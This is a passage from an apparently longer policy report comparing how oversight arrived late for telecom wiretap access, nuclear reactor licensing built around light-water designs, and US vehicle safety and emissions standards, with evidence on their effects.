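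In November 2026 a lawsuit by the privacy group EPIC forced the release of a 2022 report, commissioned by CISA, that had warned of serious weaknesses in American telephone networks. One was in SS7, a protocol that telephone companies use to route calls between networks. Senator Ron Wyden said that earlier publication would have given Congress time to set mandatory security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon attacks. That is hard to establish, because *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) cites two former officials who said the hackers had not used SS7 to get in, although one said they had used it for early reconnaissance.

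A congressional inquiry also found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and connections in the United States after regulators had restricted them. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. That alone does not show that the carrier took part, because internet traffic often crosses networks without their owners' knowledge.

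Wiretap information is also vulnerable after carriers hand it over. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating a breach of a network it uses to manage surveillance. The intruders came in through a supplier to a commercial internet provider, and the notice to Congress did not say who they were (Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026)). TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a 'Major Incident'* reported that the network held records of whom suspects had called and personal details of people under investigation. A foreign intelligence service could use such records to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

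### The arguments over built-in access

Law enforcement agencies argue that a court order is useless if nobody can carry it out. Investigators use wiretaps against kidnappers, terrorists and organised criminals, and the agencies say a change in telephone equipment should not put those people out of reach. Officials told the Justice Department's auditors that CALEA's features were extremely useful. Before the law, someone from the carrier and someone from the police had to be at the switch during a wiretap. Afterwards, a carrier could set one up remotely for any part of its network.

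The benefits were uneven. Some agencies used traditional wiretaps because they cost police about $250, compared with about $2,200 for a wiretap with the new features. The FBI gave the auditors 23 examples of failed wiretaps, all involving mobile or internet calls. But the carriers in these cases had already installed a solution or hired another company to provide one, so the examples do not show that a broader legal requirement would have helped.

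Security researchers argue that nobody can build an access point that only authorised people can use. Each access point adds software that may contain mistakes, and staff whom an intruder can impersonate or bribe. Internet engineers gave similar reasons when they refused a government request to build wiretap access into their protocols. Vermeer quotes their warning that the change would "harm network security" and lead to more illegal activity.

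The remote access that police valued also strengthens the researchers' case, because an intruder who once had to reach individual switches might now tap many lines from one system. Clipper would have concentrated the risk further, since anyone who stole both agencies' key collections could have decrypted calls from every device. Dividing the keys between two agencies protected against dishonesty in one of them, but not against a spy service that could break into both.

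The Salt Typhoon attack does not settle the argument over CALEA, because telephone companies keep call records for their own business and the hackers could have stolen those without the law. Companies would also still need some way to carry out court orders if there were no wiretap law. The attack does show that a capable foreign service will look for surveillance data, and that the companies holding it may leave known weaknesses unfixed. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company carrying a message from reading it. It also prevents police who tap the network from reading the message.

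### Effects on the design of networks

The government introduced Clipper before encrypted telephones were common. The chip changed AT&T's device but not the wider market, and the government could abandon it easily because so few people had bought devices with the chip. Its more lasting effect may have been political. Vermeer counts key escrow, the practice of storing keys for the government's use, among the policies that made the public and the technology industry distrust the government on encryption.

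CALEA was a retrofit for old landline exchanges, but it came early enough to put wiretapping functions into new digital and mobile switches that might otherwise have lacked them. Telephone calls moved to the internet because of cost and convenience, not because of the law. Congress left companies free to offer encryption they could not undo themselves. Many messaging services now do, but there is little evidence that the law encouraged them to.

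Regulators have found it easier to extend the access requirement than to strengthen the security around it. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception, with measures such as changing default passwords and fixing known flaws. Carriers' trade groups objected, and in November, under new leadership, the FCC withdrew the ruling. It said that the relevant duty covered only interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises", and that carriers had already agreed to improve their security voluntarily. Commissioner Gomez replied that the attack had shown how little incentive companies have to fix such weaknesses (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025). Carriers must still maintain the wiretapping functions, and only Congress can repeal that duty.

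## Nuclear power: licensing rules written around the reactor that had already won

Ordinary water cools most of the world's nuclear power reactors, including every commercial one now operating in the United States. These light-water reactors already dominated the American market when the government adopted general design rules in 1971. The rules described the kind of plant that utilities were already buying. Companies that later wanted to build a different kind of reactor had to show which rules did not fit their design and what should replace them.

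The architecture in this case is a reactor's combination of coolant and moderator. The coolant carries heat out of the core, usually to make steam for a turbine. The moderator slows the neutrons that splitting atoms release, which makes them more likely to split other uranium atoms. The oversight is the licensing of reactor construction and operation, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has handled since 1975.

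### The competing designs of the 1950s

Engineers in the 1950s were working on at least five main types:

- Light-water reactors use ordinary water as both coolant and moderator. Water absorbs some neutrons, so the fuel needs extra uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily. Producing this "enriched" fuel takes a large industrial plant.
- Heavy-water reactors use water that contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. It absorbs far fewer neutrons, so these reactors can run on natural uranium, but heavy water is expensive to make.
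- Gas-cooled reactors use carbon dioxide or helium as the coolant and graphite as the moderator. The early ones also ran on natural uranium. Gas carries less heat than water does, so they had to be large.
- Sodium-cooled fast reactors use liquid metal as the coolant and have no moderator. They can make more fuel than they consume, but sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water.
- Molten-salt reactors usually dissolve the fuel in hot liquid salt, which also serves as the coolant. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a small one from 1965 to 1969.

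### How light water got ahead

In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Cowan (1990) applied the theory behind Arthur's model to this contest and attributed light water's success largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was entrenched.

Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the Navy's programme, needed a reactor small enough for a submarine. Westinghouse developed one cooled by pressurised water, and General Electric one cooled by sodium. The water-cooled *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955. The sodium-cooled *Seawolf* entered service in 1957 but had leaks in its steam plant, and the Navy soon replaced its reactor with a water-cooled one.

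The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1953, before either submarine had sailed, it asked Rickover's group to build a civilian power station as well. The group adapted a reactor design meant for an aircraft carrier, and the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957. Light water did not yet lead everywhere. Britain had opened its gas-cooled station at Calder Hall in 1956, and the AEC's own demonstration programme supported sodium-cooled reactors in Michigan and Nebraska.

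The commercial breakthrough came in December 1963, when General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of about $66 million. General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. In 1966 and 1967, before any of these plants had started operating, American utilities ordered around 50 more reactors, nearly all of them light-water. The buyers therefore relied more on the manufacturers' reputations and forecasts than on the performance of large plants.

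Historians give these events different weight. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) emphasises the demonstration programme, fast-growing demand for electricity and the fixed prices. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* puts more weight on American politics, the nuclear industry's interests and accumulated know-how. These explanations are compatible with Cowan's. The naval programme helps explain why manufacturers had a water-cooled design to sell, and the fixed prices and growing demand help explain why so many utilities bought it.

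Writers disagree more deeply about whether light water was a bad choice. Cowan wrote that it "is considered inferior to other technologies". *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a blog post, goes further, saying that light water blocked alternatives that were "both safer and more economical". By Margolis and Liebowitz's standard, that claim requires evidence of a better reactor that utilities could have bought in the 1960s.

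### How licensing came to fit water-cooled plants

A US company traditionally needs two approvals for a nuclear plant, a construction permit and then an operating licence. At first the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged each plant individually, with few written standards. As applications multiplied in the late 1960s, it wrote down what it had come to expect.

The result was the general design criteria, which GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety* dates to 1971. They cover topics such as fire protection, reactor shutdown and barriers against the release of radioactive material. Under the NRC's text of the rule, they set minimum requirements for "water-cooled nuclear power plants similar in design and location" to those the AEC had already permitted. For other kinds of reactor, the criteria were only guidance.

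The rules on accidents were more closely tied to water. In a pressurised-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water liquid far above its normal boiling point. If a large pipe breaks, much of the water turns to steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay in the fuel still produces about 6 per cent of full power at first. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 180 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if nothing cools it. A rule adopted in the 1970s therefore requires the developer to show by calculation that emergency pumps can inject water in time to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, or about 1,200 degrees Celsius.

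Other rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), on cracks in metal and on failures of the shutdown system, also name light-water reactors in their titles. The government built a reactor in Idaho to test what happens when cooling water escapes, and engineers used the results to check their computer models. As a result, NRC staff learned most about light-water reactors, the design they saw most often.

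### What TerraPower had to do to license a sodium-cooled reactor

TerraPower, a company co-founded by Bill Gates, applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor called Natrium in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The reactor is designed to produce 345 megawatts of electricity and to store heat in tanks of molten salt. The company used the traditional two-stage process, known as Part 50 after its place in the federal regulations. NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) and the company's own documents show what this involved:

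1. TerraPower explained the technology to the NRC before applying. It submitted technical reports and white papers, and NRC staff checked whether its application was ready. The staff were still reviewing 13 of the technical reports after the application arrived.
2. It wrote its own design criteria to use in place of the general ones.
3. It identified rules that did not fit and asked for exemptions. The company had to show that each exemption was lawful, created no undue risk, was consistent with national defence and met at least one of a list of special circumstances.
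4. It made a different safety case. Engineers estimated how often each type of accident might happen and how much radiation it might release. They then used the results to decide which equipment needed the strictest standards.
5. It supplied evidence that the design would work. The closest precedent was a government reactor in Idaho, Experimental Breeder Reactor II, which ran from 1964 to 1994. But no earlier plant had combined all of Natrium's main features.
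6. It must still apply for an operating licence, with a final design and the results of further research.

The emergency-cooling rule shows why exemptions were necessary. TerraPower's *Regulatory Exemptions* (2024) states that the required analysis "cannot be performed" because the rule is specific to light-water reactors. The sodium coolant in the company's Natrium reactor stays liquid at close to atmospheric pressure, so it would not boil away in a leak. A second vessel around the reactor is meant to catch any leak, and the reactor can release its heat to the air without pumps injecting more coolant.

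One rule set a limit of 5 per cent uranium-235 in fuel, so TerraPower also asked for an exemption to use fuel with up to 20 per cent. It requested four exemptions in all. The NRC granted three, left one for the operating-licence stage and added another on its own initiative.

Sodium created hazards that the old rules did not cover. The staff had to consider sodium fires, the transfer of used fuel from sodium to water, and possible reactions between sodium and the molten salt. The company had not finished designing the equipment that keeps the sodium and salt apart, so the staff proposed a permit condition requiring the company to provide updates on its research.

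The company's application was 14,000 pages long, according to POWER Magazine's *A Historic First*. The NRC accepted it for review in May 2024, finished the technical review in less than 18 months and authorised the permit on 4 March 2026, about 23 months after the company applied. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC issues final safety evaluation for TerraPower’s Kemmerer Unit 1* (2025) reports that the agency had planned to complete its evaluation by August 2026.

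The cost of licensing TerraPower's reactor is harder to establish, because the government's offer of up to $2 billion also covers design and construction. NuScale, an American developer of small light-water reactors, provides a better guide. It reported spending more than $500 million to prepare its first design for NRC approval, and the NRC then took about three and a half years to review it. The two reviews are not directly comparable, because NuScale sought approval of a complete design, whereas TerraPower sought a permit based on a preliminary one. But NuScale's experience shows that licensing a new reactor can be slow and expensive even when the reactor uses ordinary water.

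Developers of other reactor types need different substitutes for the water-based rules. The Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor from X-energy, uses fuel particles with coatings that hold in radioactive material at very high temperatures. X-energy relies on these coatings for much of the protection that a conventional plant gets from a thick containment building. A developer whose reactor uses fuel dissolved in salt has to define fuel damage differently, because there are no solid fuel rods to melt. Each developer must also pay for tests, or find results from old ones, to support the new approach.

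### How much the rules held alternatives back

The American criteria of 1971 could not have caused the wave of light-water orders in 1966 and 1967, or France's decision in 1969 to switch from gas-cooled reactors to light water. The Soviet Union, which was outside the American licensing system, also developed water-cooled submarine reactors and civilian power stations based on similar technology.

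The criteria did not immediately close the American market to other designs either. In the early 1970s several US utilities ordered large gas-cooled reactors, which suggests they still thought they could license one. They cancelled all of the orders within a few years, as growth in electricity demand slowed and costs rose.

Some evidence suggests that licensing later reinforced light water's lead. In 2005 the utility Dominion replaced a Canadian reactor moderated by heavy water with a General Electric light-water design in its plans for a site in Virginia, citing the time the NRC would need to review the Canadian design. This is close to direct evidence that a licensing rule or practice changed a buyer's choice, although Dominion was only planning for a possible reactor and built neither.

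The effect may have come as much from the regulator's unfamiliarity with new designs as from the text of the rules. Kairos Power, a developer of salt-cooled reactors, applied for permits for a test reactor called Hermes and then for a pair called Hermes 2. The NRC told POWER Magazine that the second review took 60 per cent less staff effort than the first. Most applicants would see a smaller reduction, because the two Hermes designs were so similar, but light-water developers had benefited from this kind of repetition for decades.

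The exemptions look like a small part of the burden. TerraPower's requests filled a 20-page document, compared with 14,000 pages for the whole application. Any serious licensing system would have required the company to prove that its reactor was safe. The avoidable burden was working out which rules for water-cooled reactors applied, plus the risk that the NRC might disagree after the company had spent years on the design. That risk could deter investors even if the NRC eventually granted every exemption.

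### Gas in Britain and heavy water in Canada

Governments could establish other designs, as Britain and Canada did. Both started with natural uranium, which avoided dependence on American enriched fuel. Britain chose gas cooling partly because its first reactors also produced plutonium for nuclear weapons. Canada had worked on heavy water since the Second World War. A state-owned company developed the Canadian design, and Ontario's public utility ordered reactors in series, which gave engineers repeated chances to improve them. Canada later exported the design to countries including South Korea, Romania and Argentina.

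British regulators expected the operator to make a case that its particular design was safe, rather than imposing a rulebook written for water-cooled plants. Their inspectors also knew gas-cooled reactors best. Britain still gave up on gas cooling for new plants. In 1965 it chose an advanced gas-cooled reactor over American light-water designs for Dungeness B, which did not produce electricity until 1983. The next type it built was a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell, which opened in 1995.

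This is evidence against blaming American licensing rules for the worldwide success of light-water reactors. It does not show that the design was better from the beginning, because by the 1980s light-water reactors had a long lead in orders, suppliers and operating experience. Canada's heavy-water reactors lasted longer, but in 2025 Ontario approved construction of a small American-designed light-water reactor. The countries also differed in fuel supply, industrial capacity and public ownership, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of licensing.

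### The case that the alternatives failed on their merits

A simpler explanation is that most alternatives cost too much or broke down too often. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, and some of the fuel melted. At Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado, water repeatedly leaked into the helium coolant. The plant closed in 1989 after producing about 15 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power. Japan's sodium-cooled Monju reactor had a sodium fire in 1995 and hardly ran again.

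Claims that the alternative designs are safer are also disputed. The physicist Edwin Lyman reviewed several of these designs for the Union of Concerned Scientists in 2021 and concluded that they were unlikely to be significantly safer than existing plants. Cooling a reactor with sodium instead of water avoids high pressure but adds a risk of fire, and an engineer can reasonably prefer either.

But early failures are poor evidence of how good a design could have become. American light-water reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output for much of the 1970s but have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s, after operators learned from dozens of similar plants. Fort St. Vrain had no successors on which engineers could correct its faults. Experimental Breeder Reactor II ran for 30 years, and Canada's heavy-water plants were among the world's most reliable in the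 1970s and 1980s, so the alternatives were not all bound to fail.

The poor records of Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain are enough to explain why a utility would choose light water, even if the licensing rules had no influence. They do not show whether another design would have done better with as many orders as light water received. Cowan's explanation and the argument from cost can both be right, because a design that gets more orders has more chances to become cheap and reliable.

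### The 2019 law and Part 53

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in January 2019, required the NRC to create a licensing system for all reactor technologies by the end of 2027. The commissioners approved the result, called Part 53, on 26 March 2026. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* reports that the rulemaking took nearly six years and included dozens of public meetings.

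Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026. In *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), the NRC acknowledged that it had developed its existing requirements primarily for light-water reactors. The new rule is closer to a performance standard. Developers use estimates of accident risk to show that a plant is safe, and have more freedom in how they make it safe.

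Part 53 is optional. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) says that the older licensing processes remain available and that developers of existing reactor types can use Part 53 too. A copy of the general design criteria on the website CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026, still describes them as minimum requirements for water-cooled plants.

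The NRC expects reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less and perhaps to halve the cost of an application, according to NEI Magazine (2026). PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* reports that the agency estimates total savings of $152 million to $203 million, depending on the discount rate. That is small compared with the $2 billion the government offered TerraPower for one project. Estimates like this cannot account for reactors that developers abandoned before applying.

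A performance standard also leaves light-water reactors with an advantage in data. Developers need to know how often parts fail, and the industry has far more experience with pumps and valves in water-cooled plants than with the passive safety features of newer designs. The NRC staff noted this limitation when they reviewed Natrium.

### Permits granted through 2026

The NRC began issuing permits for non-water reactors before Part 53 took effect:

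| Project | Coolant | Purpose | Construction permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Tennessee | Molten salt | Testing | December 2023 |
| Abilene Christian University, Texas | Molten salt | Research | September 2024 |
| Hermes 2, Tennessee | Molten salt | Testing | November 2024 |
| Kemmerer 1, Wyoming | Sodium | Commercial electricity | March 2026 |
| Long Mott, Texas | Helium | Industrial steam and electricity | November 2026 |

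The Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026) describes the permit for TerraPower's Kemmerer plant as the first the NRC had issued for a commercial power reactor not cooled by light water. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, issued the earlier permits for such reactors. Construction began in April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). TerraPower expects to finish in February 2031.

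Long Mott is a plan for four Xe-100 reactors at a factory owned by the chemical company Dow. The construction permit came about 19 months after the application, but World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow has not made a final decision to build. The fuel's coatings are expected to allow an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for a conventional plant. If regulators accept the smaller zone, the design will gain a practical advantage from a rule that accounts for its actual risk.

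TerraPower and Dow both applied before Part 53 existed. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, told POWER Magazine that the NRC had sped up the TerraPower review without major changes to its regulations. He credited a 2024 law that changed the agency's mission. Experience from the test reactors probably also helped, and a May 2025 executive order had put pressure on the NRC to work faster. The NRC evidently did not need a new rulebook to review an application quickly, but these permits cannot show how much time Part 53 will save. Neither plant has an operating licence, so the permits show only that the NRC can approve construction quickly.

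### Timing, influence and the difficulty of rewriting the rules

The design criteria came too late to affect the original choice of reactor. By the time the AEC adopted them, manufacturers had a product to sell and utilities had placed dozens of orders. The same design would almost certainly have won without the criteria, as it did in France. The criteria probably made licensing a different design later slower and less predictable, but the size of that effect can't be measured because the alternatives failed commercially.

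The rules were easier to waive than to replace. The NRC could grant TerraPower an exemption within one review, but it took seven years from the 2019 law to produce Part 53. The original 1971 criteria are still in force, which spares existing plants the expense of changing to a new system. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In October it completed a rule that lets commercial developers use safety findings from demonstration reactors authorised by the Energy or War Department. The NRC presents this as another way to demonstrate safety, and it could help new designs that lack operating evidence, a problem that exemptions alone do not fix.

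## Motor vehicles: controls imposed after sixty years of mass use

In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. Four years later it ordered manufacturers to cut some exhaust gases by about 90 per cent. By then Americans had been buying mass-produced petrol cars for about sixty years, so both laws came too late to influence the choice between petrol, steam and electricity. They could still affect other parts of a car's design, such as its crash protection, fuel system and exhaust controls.

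### American roads before the 1966 law

The United States had 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and 93.9 million in 1966, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). The death rate on American roads fell from 24 for every 100 million miles driven in 1921 to 4.9 in 1961, without any federal standards for car design. It then rose to 5.5 in 1966, and because traffic was growing too, yearly deaths increased by 40 per cent in those five years, to 50,894.

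Until then, safety campaigns had concentrated on drivers and roads. Police recorded which driver had broken a rule, and most crashes involved some human error, so officials relied on training, enforcement and better roads. States already licensed drivers and built highways, but no single state could easily dictate the design of a car sold nationwide. Manufacturers helped fund road-safety organisations and were reluctant to publicise their products' dangers. The death rate had also been falling for a long time, so the approach seemed to be working.

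Researchers had begun to study injuries differently by the 1940s. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived an aeroplane crash during the First World War, examined how people lived through long falls and concluded that survival often depends on how a structure absorbs and spreads force. Many people who die in car crashes hit the steering column or dashboard, or are thrown out through a door. A better-designed car could save some of them even if drivers made just as many mistakes. Manufacturers offered lap belts as a factory option from 1956, but few people used them. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimates that safety equipment saved only 115 lives in 1960. Ignorance, the early half of the Collingridge dilemma, does not explain why Congress waited until 1966, because researchers already knew that better design could save lives.

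In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused car manufacturers of neglecting known dangers. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Both chambers of Congress passed safety bills unanimously that summer. The resulting law required the government to write objective, practicable standards for vehicle performance. Manufacturers would certify their own cars and would not need government approval before selling them. The first main group of standards applied to cars built from January 1968 and covered features such as seat belts, brakes, door locks and steering columns that collapse on impact.

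### How the regulator counts lives saved

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, has evaluated most of the major safety technologies by comparing deaths in vehicles built just before and just after each one was introduced. Kahane combined these results in a model. For each death in federal records of fatal crashes, the model identifies the safety equipment in the vehicle and estimates how much greater the risk would have been without it.

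Kahane estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. He calculated how many people would have died without the technology and subtracted the actual deaths. For example, if one feature halves the risk of death and another cuts the remaining risk by a fifth, 40 per cent of the original risk is left. Every 40 deaths in cars with both features then correspond to 100 deaths in cars with neither, or 60 lives saved. In 2012, 21,696 people died in cars and light trucks, and Kahane estimated that safety technology had reduced the risk to 44 per cent of its original level. About 49,300 people would therefore have died without it, which implies that it saved about 27,600 lives that year.

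*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that vehicle safety equipment saved more than 860,000 lives from 1968 to 2019. It credits the federal standards with 552,174 of these, or 64 per cent, and attributes the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. NHTSA's public announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all 860,000. The lower figure is also uncertain. It is too low if manufacturers fitted some equipment early because they expected a rule, and too high if they would eventually have fitted some of the required equipment without one.

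Vehicle design was only part of the improvement. Between 1960 and 2012 the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 per cent. Kahane attributes a 56 per cent cut in risk to vehicle technology and a 57 per cent cut to everything else, including safer roads, better medicine and changes in who was driving. (The two combine by multiplication, since 0.44 times 0.43 is about 0.19.)

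Most of the early gains in safety came from outside the car. The official report *Highway Safety 1979* credited federal standards and programmes with a 39 per cent fall in the overall death rate since 1966. But Kahane estimated that vehicle technology had cut risk by less than 10 per cent by 1975 and only 13 per cent by 1983. Older cars without the new equipment stayed on the road for years, and fewer than 15 per cent of people wore seat belts in 1983. Vehicle safety improved abruptly between 1984 and 1988, when new state laws led millions of people to use the belts already in their cars.

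### Whether safer cars encouraged riskier driving

The economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards had not reduced deaths. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he reasoned that people who feel better protected will drive faster or less carefully. He fitted a statistical model to deaths from 1947 to 1965, with factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the share of young drivers, and used it to predict how many people would have died from 1966 to 1972 without the standards. Peltzman found that actual deaths roughly matched his prediction, whereas engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the standards. His figures over time suggested that fewer people had died inside cars but more pedestrians had been killed, as his theory implied.

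NHTSA's method cannot rule this out, because it assumes that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars. Other studies have tested the theory directly. *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some sign of riskier driving but a substantial net reduction in deaths. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared American states over time. It found that belt use reduced total deaths, though by less than NHTSA had estimated, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. A trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s is better evidence for Peltzman. Drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as other drivers, perhaps because they could feel the difference the brakes made.

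The later federal estimates also help explain Peltzman's result. Simons and colleagues calculate that safety equipment saved 2,225 lives in 1972, only 601 of them because of the standards. Those figures equal about 4 per cent and 1 per cent of that year's road deaths. A model of national trends could easily miss effects that small. Peltzman was probably right that the standards had saved far fewer people by 1972 than engineers expected, but slow replacement of old cars and unworn seat belts can explain much of the shortfall, even if driving did not change.

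### The 1970 Clean Air Act

Technology-forcing means setting a standard that no existing product can meet and expecting manufacturers to invent one that does. The best-known example is the Clean Air Act of 1970. It required new cars to emit about 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by the 1975 model year, and about 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Congress based these cuts on estimates of what healthy air required rather than on what engineers knew how to build. Manufacturers faced penalties of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rules.

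Legislators had reason to distrust claims that cleaner cars were impossible. In 1964 California approved four exhaust-control devices made by independent companies, which meant new cars had to have such controls from the 1966 model year. The car manufacturers had said they needed more time, but they met the deadline with changes of their own. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The manufacturers settled the case without admitting guilt.

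In 1972 manufacturers asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to postpone the 1975 deadline, and it refused. A federal court ordered it to reconsider, partly because wrongly refusing a delay could do more economic damage than wrongly granting one. In 1973 the EPA allowed an extra year but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California. Further delays followed. Officials cited the oil crisis and a fear that the new exhaust equipment would produce sulphuric acid.

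| Exhaust gas | Original limit, grams per mile | Original model year | Model year when the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Phased in from 1994 |

Congress set a weaker limit of 1.0 gram for nitrogen oxides from 1981, so manufacturers had cut these emissions substantially well before 1994. The repeated delays show that the law was easy to soften, but the original deadlines were not useless, because the interim limits alone were strict enough to make most manufacturers adopt new equipment for 1975.

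### From the catalytic converter to the computer-controlled engine

That equipment was the catalytic converter, a container in the exhaust pipe that usually holds a ceramic honeycomb coated with metals such as platinum. As hot exhaust passes over the metals, they help carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water.

Lead ruins the converter by coating the metals. Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, so manufacturers could not use converters unless drivers could buy unleaded fuel. In 1973 the EPA ordered larger filling stations to sell it from July 1974. New cars had filler openings too narrow for the nozzles on leaded pumps, although some drivers forced the openings wider to use cheaper leaded fuel. The EPA also began reducing the lead in other petrol on health grounds, and selling leaded petrol for road vehicles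 became illegal in 1996.

Treating nitrogen oxides required the opposite reaction, one that removes oxygen. A "three-way" converter can treat all three pollutants at once, but only if the engine burns close to 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel by weight. The carburettor, the mechanical device that mixed air and fuel in most cars, could not hold that ratio accurately enough.

Engineers solved the problem with a sensor in the exhaust. Its voltage rises when the exhaust contains too little oxygen, which means too much fuel, and falls when it contains too much. A computer reads the voltage and corrects the fuel supply many times a minute. Volvo introduced the combination in California for the 1977 model year. Most new American cars had some form of computer control by 1981, and by about 1990 fuel injection had almost entirely replaced the carburettor.

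The controls had large effects. The EPA estimates that new cars emit about 99 per cent less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did. *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980* (Annest et al., 1983) found that average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent over those four years, and linked most of the fall to reduced use of leaded petrol. Part of this benefit was accidental, because the EPA had required unleaded petrol mainly to protect catalytic converters.

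Computer control also made a new kind of evasion possible. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and fully run their pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had designed the software to pass a laboratory test that regulators used as a proxy for real driving.

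### Whether a late law changed the design

The emissions law clearly changed how cars were built. When Congress acted, manufacturers had no catalytic converter ready for mass production, and buyers had little reason to pay for one because most of the benefit went to other people. The comparison with Europe is stronger evidence. European companies fitted converters to cars they exported to the United States in the 1970s but sold most of their cars at home without them until the European Community tightened its limits around 1990.

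The law's influence on fuel injection is less certain. Injection systems existed before 1970, and they improve power and fuel economy, so manufacturers would probably have adopted them eventually. The exhaust oxygen sensor, however, had little use without a three-way converter.

These changes show that late oversight can also alter a design. Bommasani and colleagues, who argue for acting early on AI, cite seat belts as a success of governance, although the federal requirement came decades into the car's history. But the emissions law did not displace the petrol engine. Government-funded research on steam and turbine engines in the 1970s produced no car that sold in large numbers. Manufacturers could keep their engine factories and add a converter, which made the law much cheaper to obey than one that required a new engine.

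Several other conditions helped. A few large companies made most of the cars, and the government could stop them from selling models that failed the test. People replace cars regularly, so regulators could clean up the whole fleet without altering vehicles already on the road. Congress also set emission limits without requiring a particular device. Honda met the original 1975 limits for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons without a catalytic converter, using an engine that ignited a small, fuel-rich charge to burn a leaner mixture.

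### What the delay cost

According to yearly estimates from Simons and colleagues, the safety standards saved 6,769 lives from 1968 to 1977, equal to about 1.3 per cent of road deaths in that decade. About 420,000 people died on American roads from 1958 to 1967. If the same standards had started in 1958 and prevented the same proportion of deaths, they would have saved roughly 5,500 lives by the end of 1967.

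This is a low estimate of the lives lost to the delay, because cars built before 1968 continued to kill people for years. A much higher estimate, about 227,000 lives, rests on the unrealistic assumption that every later improvement would also have arrived ten years sooner. In that case, the country would have saved as many lives by 2009 as it actually had by 2019. But electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, needed cheap sensors and computers that did not exist a decade earlier. Traffic was also lighter in earlier years, and people might still have left their seat belts undone. The true number of lives lost to a ten-year delay probably lies between these estimates, but the range is hard to narrow because nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay.

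Delays continued after the law passed. The government first ordered automatic crash protection, which included airbags, in 1970. After postponements, a withdrawal in 1981 and a Supreme Court case in 1983, airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s.

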